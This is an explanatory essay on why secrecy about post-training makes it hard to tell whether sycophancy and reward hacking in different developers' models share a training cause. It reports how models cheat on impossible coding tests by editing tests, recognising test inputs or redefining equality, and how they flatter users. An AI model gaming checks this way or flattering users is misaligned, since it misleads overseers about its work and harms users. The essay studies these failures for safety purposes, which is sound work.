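# How secrecy about post-training keeps AI failures from being traced to shared methods

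## Post-training and the question of shared causes

A large language model first learns to predict text, and it picks up most of its knowledge that way. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, and it shapes how the model answers questions and acts on tasks. Developers keep much of it secret, including which example answers they used, how they scored the model's attempts, and what tasks they had it practise on. This secrecy becomes a safety problem when a company traces a model's fault to post-training, because other companies may train their models in the same way and may need to know what it found.

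Suppose developer A reports that its newest model has started to fail and names a training cause, such as a scoring rule that favoured the wrong answers. Developer B released a model months ago, after writing down an argument that the model was safe enough, and has not changed the model since. Does B's argument still hold after A's report?

That depends on whether B's training resembles A's closely enough to produce the same fault. Judging the resemblance involves several separate questions, which are easier to see after going through the stages of post-training in order.

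### From example answers to reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains its models. OpenAI takes a model that can predict text, fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from various sources. Other pipelines add or drop a stage, but this outline is common.

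Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate chosen example answers. It mostly teaches form, but later stages of training depend on it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, describes a model whose search queries were so malformed before fine-tuning that every attempt failed the format check in the same way. The reward stayed flat, so the model had nothing to learn from. Two developers could therefore use the same reward and see quite different effects because their models were in different condition when reinforcement learning began.

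In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score called a reward signal, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classic version, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. The developer then trains the main model against those predictions, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less compute because it trains on the pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

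One training run may combine several reward signals. OpenAI's list includes whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. OpenAI adds that the choice and relative weighting of these signals shape the model's final behaviour. An invented example shows how much the weighting matters.

A user asks what the model thinks of a plan to put all their savings into a shop. The plan has a serious flaw. The model produces one frank answer, which points out the flaw, and one flattering answer, which praises the plan. Two scores, each between 0 and 1, make up the reward. For correctness the frank answer gets 0.9 and the flattering one 0.5. For user approval the frank answer gets 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The total reward is the weighted sum:

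reward = w × correctness + (1 − w) × approval

| Weight on correctness | Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.80** | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | **0.70** | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | **0.70** |

The flattering answer wins once the weight on correctness falls below 5/9, or about 0.56. Both scores are the same in every row. Someone who knew only that the developer "uses a user-approval score" could not say which answer the training favours. (A real run adds up such comparisons over a great many prompts, so one should expect a gradual shift in behaviour and no clean threshold.)

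The flattering answer is an example of sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI suspects that changing the balance of its reward signals helped produce the sycophantic GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

### Environments, graders and borrowed outputs

Developers often use RL environments to train models in coding, mathematics and tool use. An environment consists of a task, the tools the model may use, and a grader, which is a program or model that scores the output. The score is used to calculate the reward. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers who train this way often skip preference tuning, so two pipelines can differ by a whole stage.

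A grader can be as simple as a set of software tests, or it can be another company's model. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which describes training an agent for long research tasks, used a fast model from the Qwen family to judge every attempt and passed the uncertain cases to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The training then compared each attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same question.

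Because graders have gaps, a model can get a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair a faulty function that will be graded on ten tests can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results. It gets full marks, but the function is still broken. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the success of reasoning models trained on checkable answers has made this problem more prominent. It also describes one attempt to fix it, which is to use graders that score intermediate steps. Two developers who both train on "coding tasks with tests" may differ greatly in their exposure to reward hacking, depending on how good their tests are.

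Much of the data used in post-training comes from other models, which write example answers, write both responses in a preference pair, or judge which response is better. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

OLMo 3, a model family with an openly documented pipeline, shows this in detail. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides its DPO data into 125,000 pairs of better and worse answers chosen by a fixed heuristic, another 125,000 that GPT-4.1 chose from answers by 23 open-source models, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage, and the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. When the researchers trained on each of the two large blocks separately, the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophancy than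 the heuristic ones.

That finding means that reading through the data may not reveal a shared cause. The paper's title states that *neutral* data can transmit the trait. B could search its preference pairs for flattery, find none, and still have the ingredient.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that production teams run the sequence repeatedly as they revise their preference data, safety policies and reward models. B's deployed model came from one version of B's pipeline, and the engineers who look into A's report may by then be working with a later version.

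### Four claims in one

A shared cause is a training ingredient that is present in two developers' pipelines and produces the failure in both. To say that B's model has A's problem for A's reason is to make four claims at once:

1. The ingredient caused A's failure.
2. B's pipeline contains the ingredient.
3. B's dose is large enough. The dose is how much training the ingredient affected and how strongly it influenced the reward.
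4. Nothing in B's training offsets it. An offsetting signal is another part of the training that holds the failure in check.

A model's developer normally holds the evidence that a particular training ingredient caused the model's failure. The most direct test is an ablation, which means repeating the training without that ingredient to see whether the failure disappears. This requires the developer's data and code, and a good deal of computing power. Outside researchers could compare the stages of OLMo 3 because its pipeline is open. For a closed model, they have the developer's published account and must judge how far to trust it.

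Suppose company A attributes a failure to one ingredient of its post-training. Company B can check its own records for the same ingredient, but only if A has described it clearly. If A blames "user feedback", B has to guess whether A means thumbs-up clicks, written ratings or the length of conversations, which have different faults. Sometimes a third company holds some of the relevant information. A team that uses GPT-4.1 as a grader, for example, may not know how OpenAI trained it. If the fault comes from a bias in how GPT-4.1 grades, the team may have passed that fault on to its own model without having any record that would reveal it.

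The dose is harder to establish, because A and B each know only how much of the ingredient went into their own run, and the comparison needs both figures. Even then, A's figure shows only that a certain dose was enough to cause harm in A's pipeline. The smallest harmful dose could be well below it, and finding out would take a series of further training runs. Weights alone are also a poor measure of dose. In the shop example with equal weights, suppose B's approval score hardly distinguishes the two answers, giving 0.6 to the frank one and 0.7 to the flattering one. The frank answer then wins by 0.75 to 0.60, so B gets the opposite result from A with the same signal at the same weight.

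B has the evidence about offsetting signals, though it may not recognize it. Suppose B's reward also subtracts 0.1 for praise that the facts do not support. With the original scores and equal weights, the flattering answer drops from 0.70 to 0.60 and loses to the frank one at 0.65. B may have added that penalty for an unrelated reason, perhaps to make answers shorter and drier. If a later team removes the penalty as unnecessary, the failure will appear, although B's pipeline had contained the ingredient that A named all along.

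So A can publish everything it knows about its own failure and still settle only the claim about A. B can search its own records for the same cause, but only as well as A's description allows. An outsider usually has neither set of records. B can rule out this cause by showing that any one of the claims about its own model is false. If the ingredient never entered B's pipeline, for example, the dose and the offsetting signals no longer matter. B's model may still have failed for another reason, since a model can become sycophantic or learn to cheat in more than one way.

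### What A's report does to B's safety case

The argument B wrote down before release is, in its full form, a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will run. A developer typically prepares one before a major decision such as deployment, and an independent third party reviews it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

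AI developers still fall short of that standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues, and described true safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. "Safety case" can therefore mean anything from a rigorous document to an early attempt at one, and B's may well be an early attempt.

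Suppose B's case for its coding model rests on two premises: the model never cheated in 500 test tasks, and the graders in its training gave full marks only for real solutions. A now reports that its model learned to cheat because a grader of a common design had a loophole. If B used that design, the second premise is in doubt, and how much to doubt it depends on the four claims above.

A's report can also weaken the support B draws from test results, even without a shared cause. If A's model passed similar tests before release and cheated afterwards, then passing such tests is weaker evidence than B had assumed, however different B's training was from A's.

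B's model is as safe or unsafe as it was the day before, but B has lost some of its grounds for calling it safe. Developers shouldn't have to withdraw their models whenever a competitor publishes a vague report, but a developer in B's position should check whether its safety argument still holds and give its reviewers a written answer.

Updating a safety case would be routine in older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they take the system out of service. This upkeep is harder for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the difficulties: a continuous flow of evidence to verify and track by version, arguments that need revision as behaviour changes, and no common standards or tools for this work. These difficulties arise even with evidence a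 developer can collect, and a competitor's training records are harder to obtain.

Existing rules and guidelines do account for safety arguments that stop being valid. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the journalist 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI's September guidelines require a plan for pausing all related training runs as soon as a new problem, such as a newly found security hole, might invalidate the safety case. That provision covers models still in training, whereas B's model has already been released to customers.

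The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to comply with the AI Act, comes closer to B's situation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory to justify why the large-scale risks from its model are acceptable, and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The signatory must update its report if something materially undermines the justification, such as a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model", which could be another company's.

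The glossary of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) counts a model as similar if the signatory assumes, from the information available to it, that the model has materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do, and what its tools and setting allow). The definition does not mention training methods, so it could exclude a smaller model that shares B's faulty grader and include an equally capable rival with entirely different training. OpenAI has reasoned similarly about its own incident reports, which it hopes will reveal "problems other AI developers might encounter as their systems reach similar capabilities", as quoted in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

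Capability is a poor guide to whether two models share a faulty reward, though it is sensible to monitor and outsiders can measure it, which is probably part of its appeal. The Code allows for a better test, because its list of grounds for an update is open-ended and signatories write their own conditions of expiry. B could state that its justification lapses if another developer traces a serious failure to a grader, dataset or reward signal that B also uses. B could apply this condition only if it knew what the other developer had used.

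## Why the same failure in two models does not show the same cause

Like everyone else, developer B can see how both models behave, but it usually does not know what developer A used in post-training. If both models flatter their users, that alone does not show that both developers rewarded flattery. Researchers have given the same tests to models from many developers and found sycophancy and reward hacking across the industry, but the results are much weaker evidence of the causes.

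### Sycophancy in many models

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues showed that sycophancy was widespread among commercial assistants. They suggested that this was because people often preferred well-written sycophantic answers, as did the models trained to predict people's preferences. Preference tuning became the usual explanation for sycophancy, but Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, object that later papers repeated this explanation widely and rarely tested it against earlier stages of training.

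*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports more recent sycophancy rates for 17 models. The averages were 40% for the Mistral family, 35% for Qwen, 30% for Gemma, 12% for GPT and 11% for Gemini. All eight closed models had rates at or below 17.5%.

All of these families show sycophancy, but knowing the developer doesn't help much in predicting how much. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, and one Gemma model scored 8.1%, below the Gemini average. The topic mattered about as much as the family. Across all models, the rate was 39% for questions about education and 7% for questions about the environment. Among the 12 models with a public capability score, the more capable ones tended to be less sycophantic. The low rates of the closed models may therefore reflect their general ability, something in their secret post-training, or both.

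The evidence for closed models goes little further than this. A few developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved after each stage of training. Researchers can use these to see when the failure appears, as Yang and colleagues did for three small open models. The table gives their results on two tests. The first measures how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user pushed back. The second measures how often it sided with an opinion the user had stated, where 50% would be neutral. The base model has been trained only to predict text.

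| Test and model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushback, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

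Preference tuning made Tülu 3 less sycophantic on one test and more sycophantic on the other. On the pushback test, it lowered Tülu 3's score and raised OLMo 3's. With a third test included, preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the final level was already present after supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3's largest jump on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came from the reinforcement learning that followed preference tuning.

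This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, its preference-tuning stage. DPO added between two and four points on the three tests that Yang and colleagues used. Both teams had the training data and the checkpoints, yet they blamed different stages. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what each team counted as sycophancy.

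In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in detail that the same failure in two models does not show the same cause. They asked 13 checkpoints from five model lineages multiple-choice questions with and without an added line such as "I think the answer is B". From the probabilities each model gave to the answer letters, they calculated the correct answer's lead over the suggested one without the added line, and how much the line reduced that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead.

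Suppose a user suggests answer B, and this reduces the original answer's lead over B by 2 units in each of two models. A model that started with a lead of 1 switches to B, and a model that started with a lead of 5 does not. The second model looks less sycophantic, even though the user's opinion had the same effect on both. In the models tested, post-training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty, so a low sycophancy score can come from training that discouraged deference or from training that only increased the model's confidence in its answers.

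After separating the two quantities, Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins. One, deference to a claim in the prompt, was already present in every base model. The base models also ranked suggestions by source much as the post-trained models did, placing a professor's above that of a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training left the order of two such suggestions unchanged in 196 of 200 comparisons.

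The pattern was different when the user challenged an answer by replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models mostly kept their answers, but the released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those they had given with the highest confidence. The effect of each training stage again depended on the recipe. In Tülu 3, the problem was worst after supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning then reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

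If A and B both announce that their models are "sycophantic", the behaviour may have come from pretraining (learning to predict text) in one model and from post-training in the other. Yao and colleagues mostly studied models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used only multiple-choice answers, so the exact split may not carry over to the largest systems.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

Reward hacking is easier to compare across developers, because one can build tasks that nobody can pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes 103 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench, and alters their tests to contradict the written instructions. The "one-off" version changes a single test to require a wrong value, for example 3 where the right answer is 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another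 that requires a different result from the same input. The prompt told the model to stop and report a flawed test, so any pass counts as cheating.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting repairs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%, and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. A reader might well suspect a common cause from those three figures.

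The transcripts make a shared cause look less likely. GPT-5 and o3 each cheated in four ways, each making up more than 14% of the model's cheating. They edited the tests, wrote code that recognised a particular test, redefined "equal to" so that a comparison always succeeded, and counted how often a function ran so that the same input could produce two outputs. The Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of cases.

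The same remedy also had different effects on the models. When the researchers gave them a way to quit and call for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell far less. Making the tests read-only worked particularly well on Opus 4.1, since it cheated mainly by editing them.

This shows that two models with cheating rates four points apart can cheat in very different ways, and that a fix that works for one developer may do little for another. It does not prove that the causes differ, because the same loophole in a grader could lead one model to edit tests and another to redefine equality, depending on their abilities and the rest of their training.

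### What METR's 44 incidents can and cannot tell

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems for serious risks, keeps the best-known collection of cases from real use and testing. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an AI agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR gathered them for its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for that report.

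The 44 incidents METR collected don't support comparisons between companies. METR took 24 of them from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking developers by these cases would largely measure how much detail each one publishes. Another 18 came from METR's own capability evaluations, in which it had found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Participating companies shared the last two anonymously, so outsiders can't match them to a model.

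METR acknowledges these limits and says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. The catalogue is good evidence that more than one developer has the problem. It can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour, because nobody knows how many agent runs the cases came from, and METR did not intend it to identify training causes.

### Five ways to arrive at the same failure

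Suppose A's model and B's model both cheat on the same coding tests. The obvious explanation is that both developers rewarded the same thing in the same way. Checking this requires the reward settings from both companies and, ideally, an ablation in each pipeline. METR has asked for roughly this kind of access. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour and considers ablations useful for the most thorough inquiries. A statement from both companies that they "use reinforcement learning on code" would not be enough, for the reasons given in the shop example.

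#### Similar pretraining text

Both models may have picked up the tendency before post-training began. Developers draw on much the same public internet, and the base models in Yao's study, which came from four organisations, all deferred to claims in the prompt before any post-training. The record that would settle this is the base checkpoint. If it already shows the failure on a suitable test, post-training cannot be the whole story. (The test does need care, since base models often ramble or invent further questions of their own.)

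When two models share a base, their pretraining can't account for differences in how often they fail. Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and the openly documented Tülu 3 were both trained from the same Llama 3.1 base model. When a user named a wrong alternative after the model had answered, Llama 3.1 Instruct gave up nearly all of even its most firmly held answers. Tülu 3 gave up between a third and three quarters of them, depending on the training stage. Outsiders can run such comparisons on open models, but the developers of closed models seldom release a base checkpoint.

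#### Distillation

Company B may have trained its model on outputs from Company A's model, or both may have trained on outputs from a third company's model. The failure would then have one origin, even though Company B never used the method that first produced it.

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning, which is usually blamed for sycophancy, was not the cause, largely because the models they studied were already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference tuning, and that these examples were on average about as sycophantic, by an internal measure, as the preference data. But a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples came from frontier models, whose developers had already used preference tuning on them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace the sycophancy any further back because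 the training recipes are secret. Preference tuning at one company could still be the source of sycophancy that shows up at another company as a fine-tuning problem.

A model can also pick up a trait from another model's text when that text looks unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this "subliminal learning". In their experiments, a model with a certain trait, such as a fondness for owls, wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picked up the trait. The effect depended on both models having started from the same or a closely matched base, so it is a poor explanation for similarities between models that different companies pretrained from scratch. Models can still learn to give flattering or evasive answers by imitating another model's answers, even if they have different bases.

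To test for distillation, B needs a log of which model and version generated each training example. It could then replace those examples with ones from another source and retrain. If the failure goes away, B has learned that it came through those examples, but someone else has the records that explain why the other model had it.

#### A common supplier

Developers buy some of their RL environments from outside suppliers. In early 2026, Barber and Denain reported what they had learned from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Suppliers sell environments and tasks either to a single customer or to several laboratories at once, and two founders independently said that an exclusive sale costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A single task often costs between $200 and $2,000, so buyers have a good financial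 reason to accept environments that their competitors can also buy.

If a training environment contains a loophole, several models trained in it can learn to exploit it. The interviewees said that resistance to reward hacking is the most important quality of an environment. One researcher described models that look up a solution online or find the bug fix in a later version of the software project. One founder said that making a grader withstand this takes many rounds of revision.

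The evidence for a common supplier is split between the seller and its customers. A seller knows who bought an environment, but often has little idea what they did with it. Barber and Denain quote a founder who could not say how much customers were using environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing example answers to imitate. The buyer knows how it used the environment but may not know who else has it. An investigator would need the sales records, the version each customer received and the training logs. They would then have to test whether the failure disappears when a developer repairs or removes that environment.

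It is unknown how often suppliers spread a fault this way. The post doesn't give the share of sales that are non-exclusive, and one founder saw "substantially more in-housing" as laboratories build up their own teams, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. In-house teams can make the same mistake independently, for example if two engineers each forget to remove the later versions of a software project. A report from A describing the loophole would therefore be more useful to B than one that only names the supplier.

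#### A fault in the test

Finally, the two models may have less in common than the test suggests. Their cheating rates on ImpossibleBench were similar under some prompts and very different under another. The loosest prompt told models to follow the specification *and* pass all the tests, which was impossible. With that prompt and the next loosest, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting puzzles. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%.

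Sycophancy tests have similar weaknesses. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits SycEval, the source of the pushback test in the table above, and notes that it varies the timing and strength of the user's objection together. The audit also cites findings that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions can shift safety scores by 5 to 20 percentage points. If several companies' models fail the same questionable test, the common cause could be the test itself.

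An agent can also do something alarming because it misread its instructions or because the test environment misled it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on "model forensics", argues that a bad action is not enough to establish bad intent, and that closer investigation of worrying behaviour has mostly turned up benign explanations. Investigators can check for these by requesting the transcripts, exact prompts and environment settings, then rerunning the incident with one condition changed at a time. Of the five explanations, this one takes the least work to check, so it makes sense to do so before anyone opens the training logs.

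### How much a matching failure is worth

An invented example gives a sense of how weak the evidence from a matching failure can be. A has blamed its failure on a training method, M. An outsider thinks it equally likely that B did or did not use M. The failure appears in 80% of models trained with M and in 60% of models trained without it. With 200 developers in B's position, the expected numbers are:

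| | Model fails | Model does not fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer used M | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Developer did not use M | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If B's model fails, B is one of the 140 developers whose models fail, 80 of whom used M. The probability that B used M therefore rises from 0.5 to 80/140, or about 0.57. If B's model does not fail, the probability drops to 20/60, or about 0.33. The failure changes the outsider's estimate only slightly, and less than its absence would.

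Now suppose B confirms that it used M. Was M *needed* for the failure? Of the 100 developers who used M, 80 have failing models, but 60 would have had them anyway. M made the difference for the other 20, so the probability is

(0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.25.

This rests on two assumptions. The first is that there is no confounding, meaning that developers who use M don't differ from the rest in some other way that affects the failure, such as buying from the same environment supplier. The second is that M never prevents the failure in a model that would otherwise have it. Preference tuning seems to violate the second assumption, since it lowered some of the sycophancy scores above. Without the second assumption, the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.5, because only 40 in 100 models would have been fine without M, so M was necessary for at most 40 of the 80 failures.

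An outsider who knows only that B's model fails has even less reason to attribute the failure to M. Under the original assumptions, M was both present and needed for the failure in 20 of the 140 failing models, or about 14%.

The result depends heavily on how common the failure is without M. If only 10% of models failed without it, B's failure would raise the probability that B was trained with M from 0.5 to about 0.89. If B were then confirmed to have used M, the probability that it would not have failed without M would be 0.875. Sycophancy in general is weak evidence of a shared method because it is so common. Even the base models in Yang's study abandoned between 59% and 78% of their correct answers under pushback.

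If both models cheated by counting function calls in the same peculiar way, that would be much stronger evidence of a common origin than similar cheating rates. But the origin could still be distillation or a shared environment, so B would have reason to look for a common origin without knowing which kind.

Finding the same failure in more models adds less evidence for M if the models share another possible cause. For example, ten sycophantic models from ten companies are not ten independent pieces of evidence if all ten learned from similar internet text, since that text would raise the failure rate with or without M.

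### When a shared cause is the best guess

There is a reasonable case for presuming that the same failure in two models has the same cause. Yang and colleagues write that training pipelines have converged on a "quasi-standard" of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and many developers say openly that they train this way. If nearly everyone uses a method, an outsider doesn't need to infer from a model's failure that its developer used it. One common cause is also a simpler explanation than a separate accident at each company. And waiting for proof could be harmful, because the proof is in records that the companies don't share.

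When two models show the same failure and developer A blames a method that developer B is known to use, that method seems the right place for B to look first. B should search its own records for the suspected ingredient, run A's tests on its own model, ask its suppliers whether they have heard of the problem, and tell whoever reviews its safety case. A regulator could fairly put the same question to every developer that uses the method. These checks are worth doing even if a shared cause is less likely than not, because they take little effort compared with the harm of overlooking a real fault.

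Wide use of a method does not establish that it caused a failure. If the prior in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the probability that B used M, given that its model failed, rises to 0.96, but the chance that M was needed for the failure stays at 0.25. Even if every developer is known to use a method, its effect remains uncertain, and there are no developers without it to compare against. Avoiding M does not rule out the failure either, since 60 of the 100 models trained without it in the example also fail.

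The distinction matters most when B decides how to fix the failure. A developer with a pipeline like Tülu 3's might read a report blaming sycophancy on preference tuning, assume the cause is the same in its own model, and drop that stage. But in Yao and colleagues' tests, the Tülu 3 checkpoint from before preference tuning gave in most readily when a user objected, so the developer would have removed the stage that was limiting the failure.

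## How OpenAI traced two failures in its own training records

A developer that first traces a failure through its own training records is less likely to remove the wrong training stage. OpenAI has published two accounts of doing this, one about the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and one about a habit of mentioning goblins, which grew over several models before the company explained it in April 2026. The goblin habit did far less harm, but OpenAI showed much more of its evidence about it.

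### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which gave other developers almost nothing to act on. On May 2 it published a fuller account, explaining that it often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. This time the changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others", and each had looked beneficial by itself. One was an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

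OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" once they were combined. It believed the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

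The shop example shows how this could happen without anyone turning the primary signal down. Suppose the weights start at 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on approval, and two separate changes each add 0.25 to approval. With either change alone, correctness makes up 0.8/1.25, or 64%, of the total weight, and the frank answer still scores higher. With both, its share falls to 0.8/1.5, or 53%, just below the 5/9 threshold under which the flattering answer scores higher. Each change would pass its own test. After the failure, removing either change would fix it, so an investigator who tried removing only one would blame that one.

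OpenAI does not list the records it consulted, but its claims imply several. It needed a list of everything that had changed since the previous version, and the results of the separate tests. To know that the primary signal had lost influence, it needed each signal's weight before and after the change, and preferably the scores each signal gave during training. It had less evidence about sycophancy itself because it had no pre-release test for it. The general tests looked good, and so did the A/B test, a trial of the new version on a small number of users, though some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. To compare versions properly, someone would have had to measure sycophancy in saved copies afterward.

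OpenAI probably had copies suitable for an ablation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different recipes, and that OpenAI released the one known internally as HH. If one candidate differed from HH mainly in lacking the thumbs signal and flattered users much less, comparing the two would come close to an ablation. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters describe such a comparison.

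Hill and Valentino-DeVries state the cause more firmly than OpenAI did. They report that teams examined HH's ingredients and "discovered the culprit", which was that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their article appeared seven months after the failure, so OpenAI may have learned more since its early assessment. The reporters may also have simplified what they were told, and they do not say what test identified the cause. Until someone publishes that test, OpenAI's hedged version is safer to rely on.

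According to the article, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, but chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. GG was one of them. If the thumbs signal was new in HH, it can't explain why GG already flattered people. Comparing the two versions would explain only why HH flattered people more.

OpenAI did not disclose the weights, what the primary signal measured, the share of each data source or any ablation. Readers have filled some of these gaps themselves. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from his post-training course, Nathan Lambert says the clicks entered through a reward model and the resulting signal "overpowered" the primary rewards. His reading is plausible, but OpenAI wrote only that the primary signal's influence had weakened, and did not explain how a click became a score.

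OpenAI's posts leave unclear how new its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was. The first post described this feedback as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches models. The second said the April update had *introduced* an additional signal based on it. Perhaps the company had used the feedback in some other way before. A rival that has trained on such feedback for a year can't tell whether its own setup resembles OpenAI's before or after the update.

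### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users found GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar after its launch in November 2025. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI did not publish the word's baseline rate, but the company was not especially alarmed at the time, which suggests that the word was still rare.

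The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and some users complained of goblins in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *the goblins came back to haunt us*. This time OpenAI broke down its traffic by the personality users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which makes the word about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as in the rest of the traffic. To find this, OpenAI needed production logs that recorded each user's personality setting.

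The concentration alone did not show that training was at fault, because Nerdy had its own system prompt, which told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Those instructions might well lead a model to mention goblins even if training had never rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the habit. But mentions seemed to increase from one model to the next, so the company suspected that its personality training was amplifying them.

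#### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI then examined outputs it had saved from reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. Keeping the task fixed matters because a request for a fantasy story will produce more goblins than a tax question, and may also score higher or lower for unrelated reasons.

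The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned creatures, with a "positive uplift" in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets with positive uplift, not the share of comparisons the goblin answer won. If uplift means the average difference in score within a dataset, which OpenAI doesn't specify, a dataset can count as positive even when the goblin answer lost most of the comparisons. For example, in an invented dataset of ten tasks, the goblin answer scores 0.1 lower on seven tasks and 0.5 higher on three, so the average difference is (−0.7 + 1.5)/10 = +0.08. The reverse can happen too. The percentage also doesn't show how large the uplift was.

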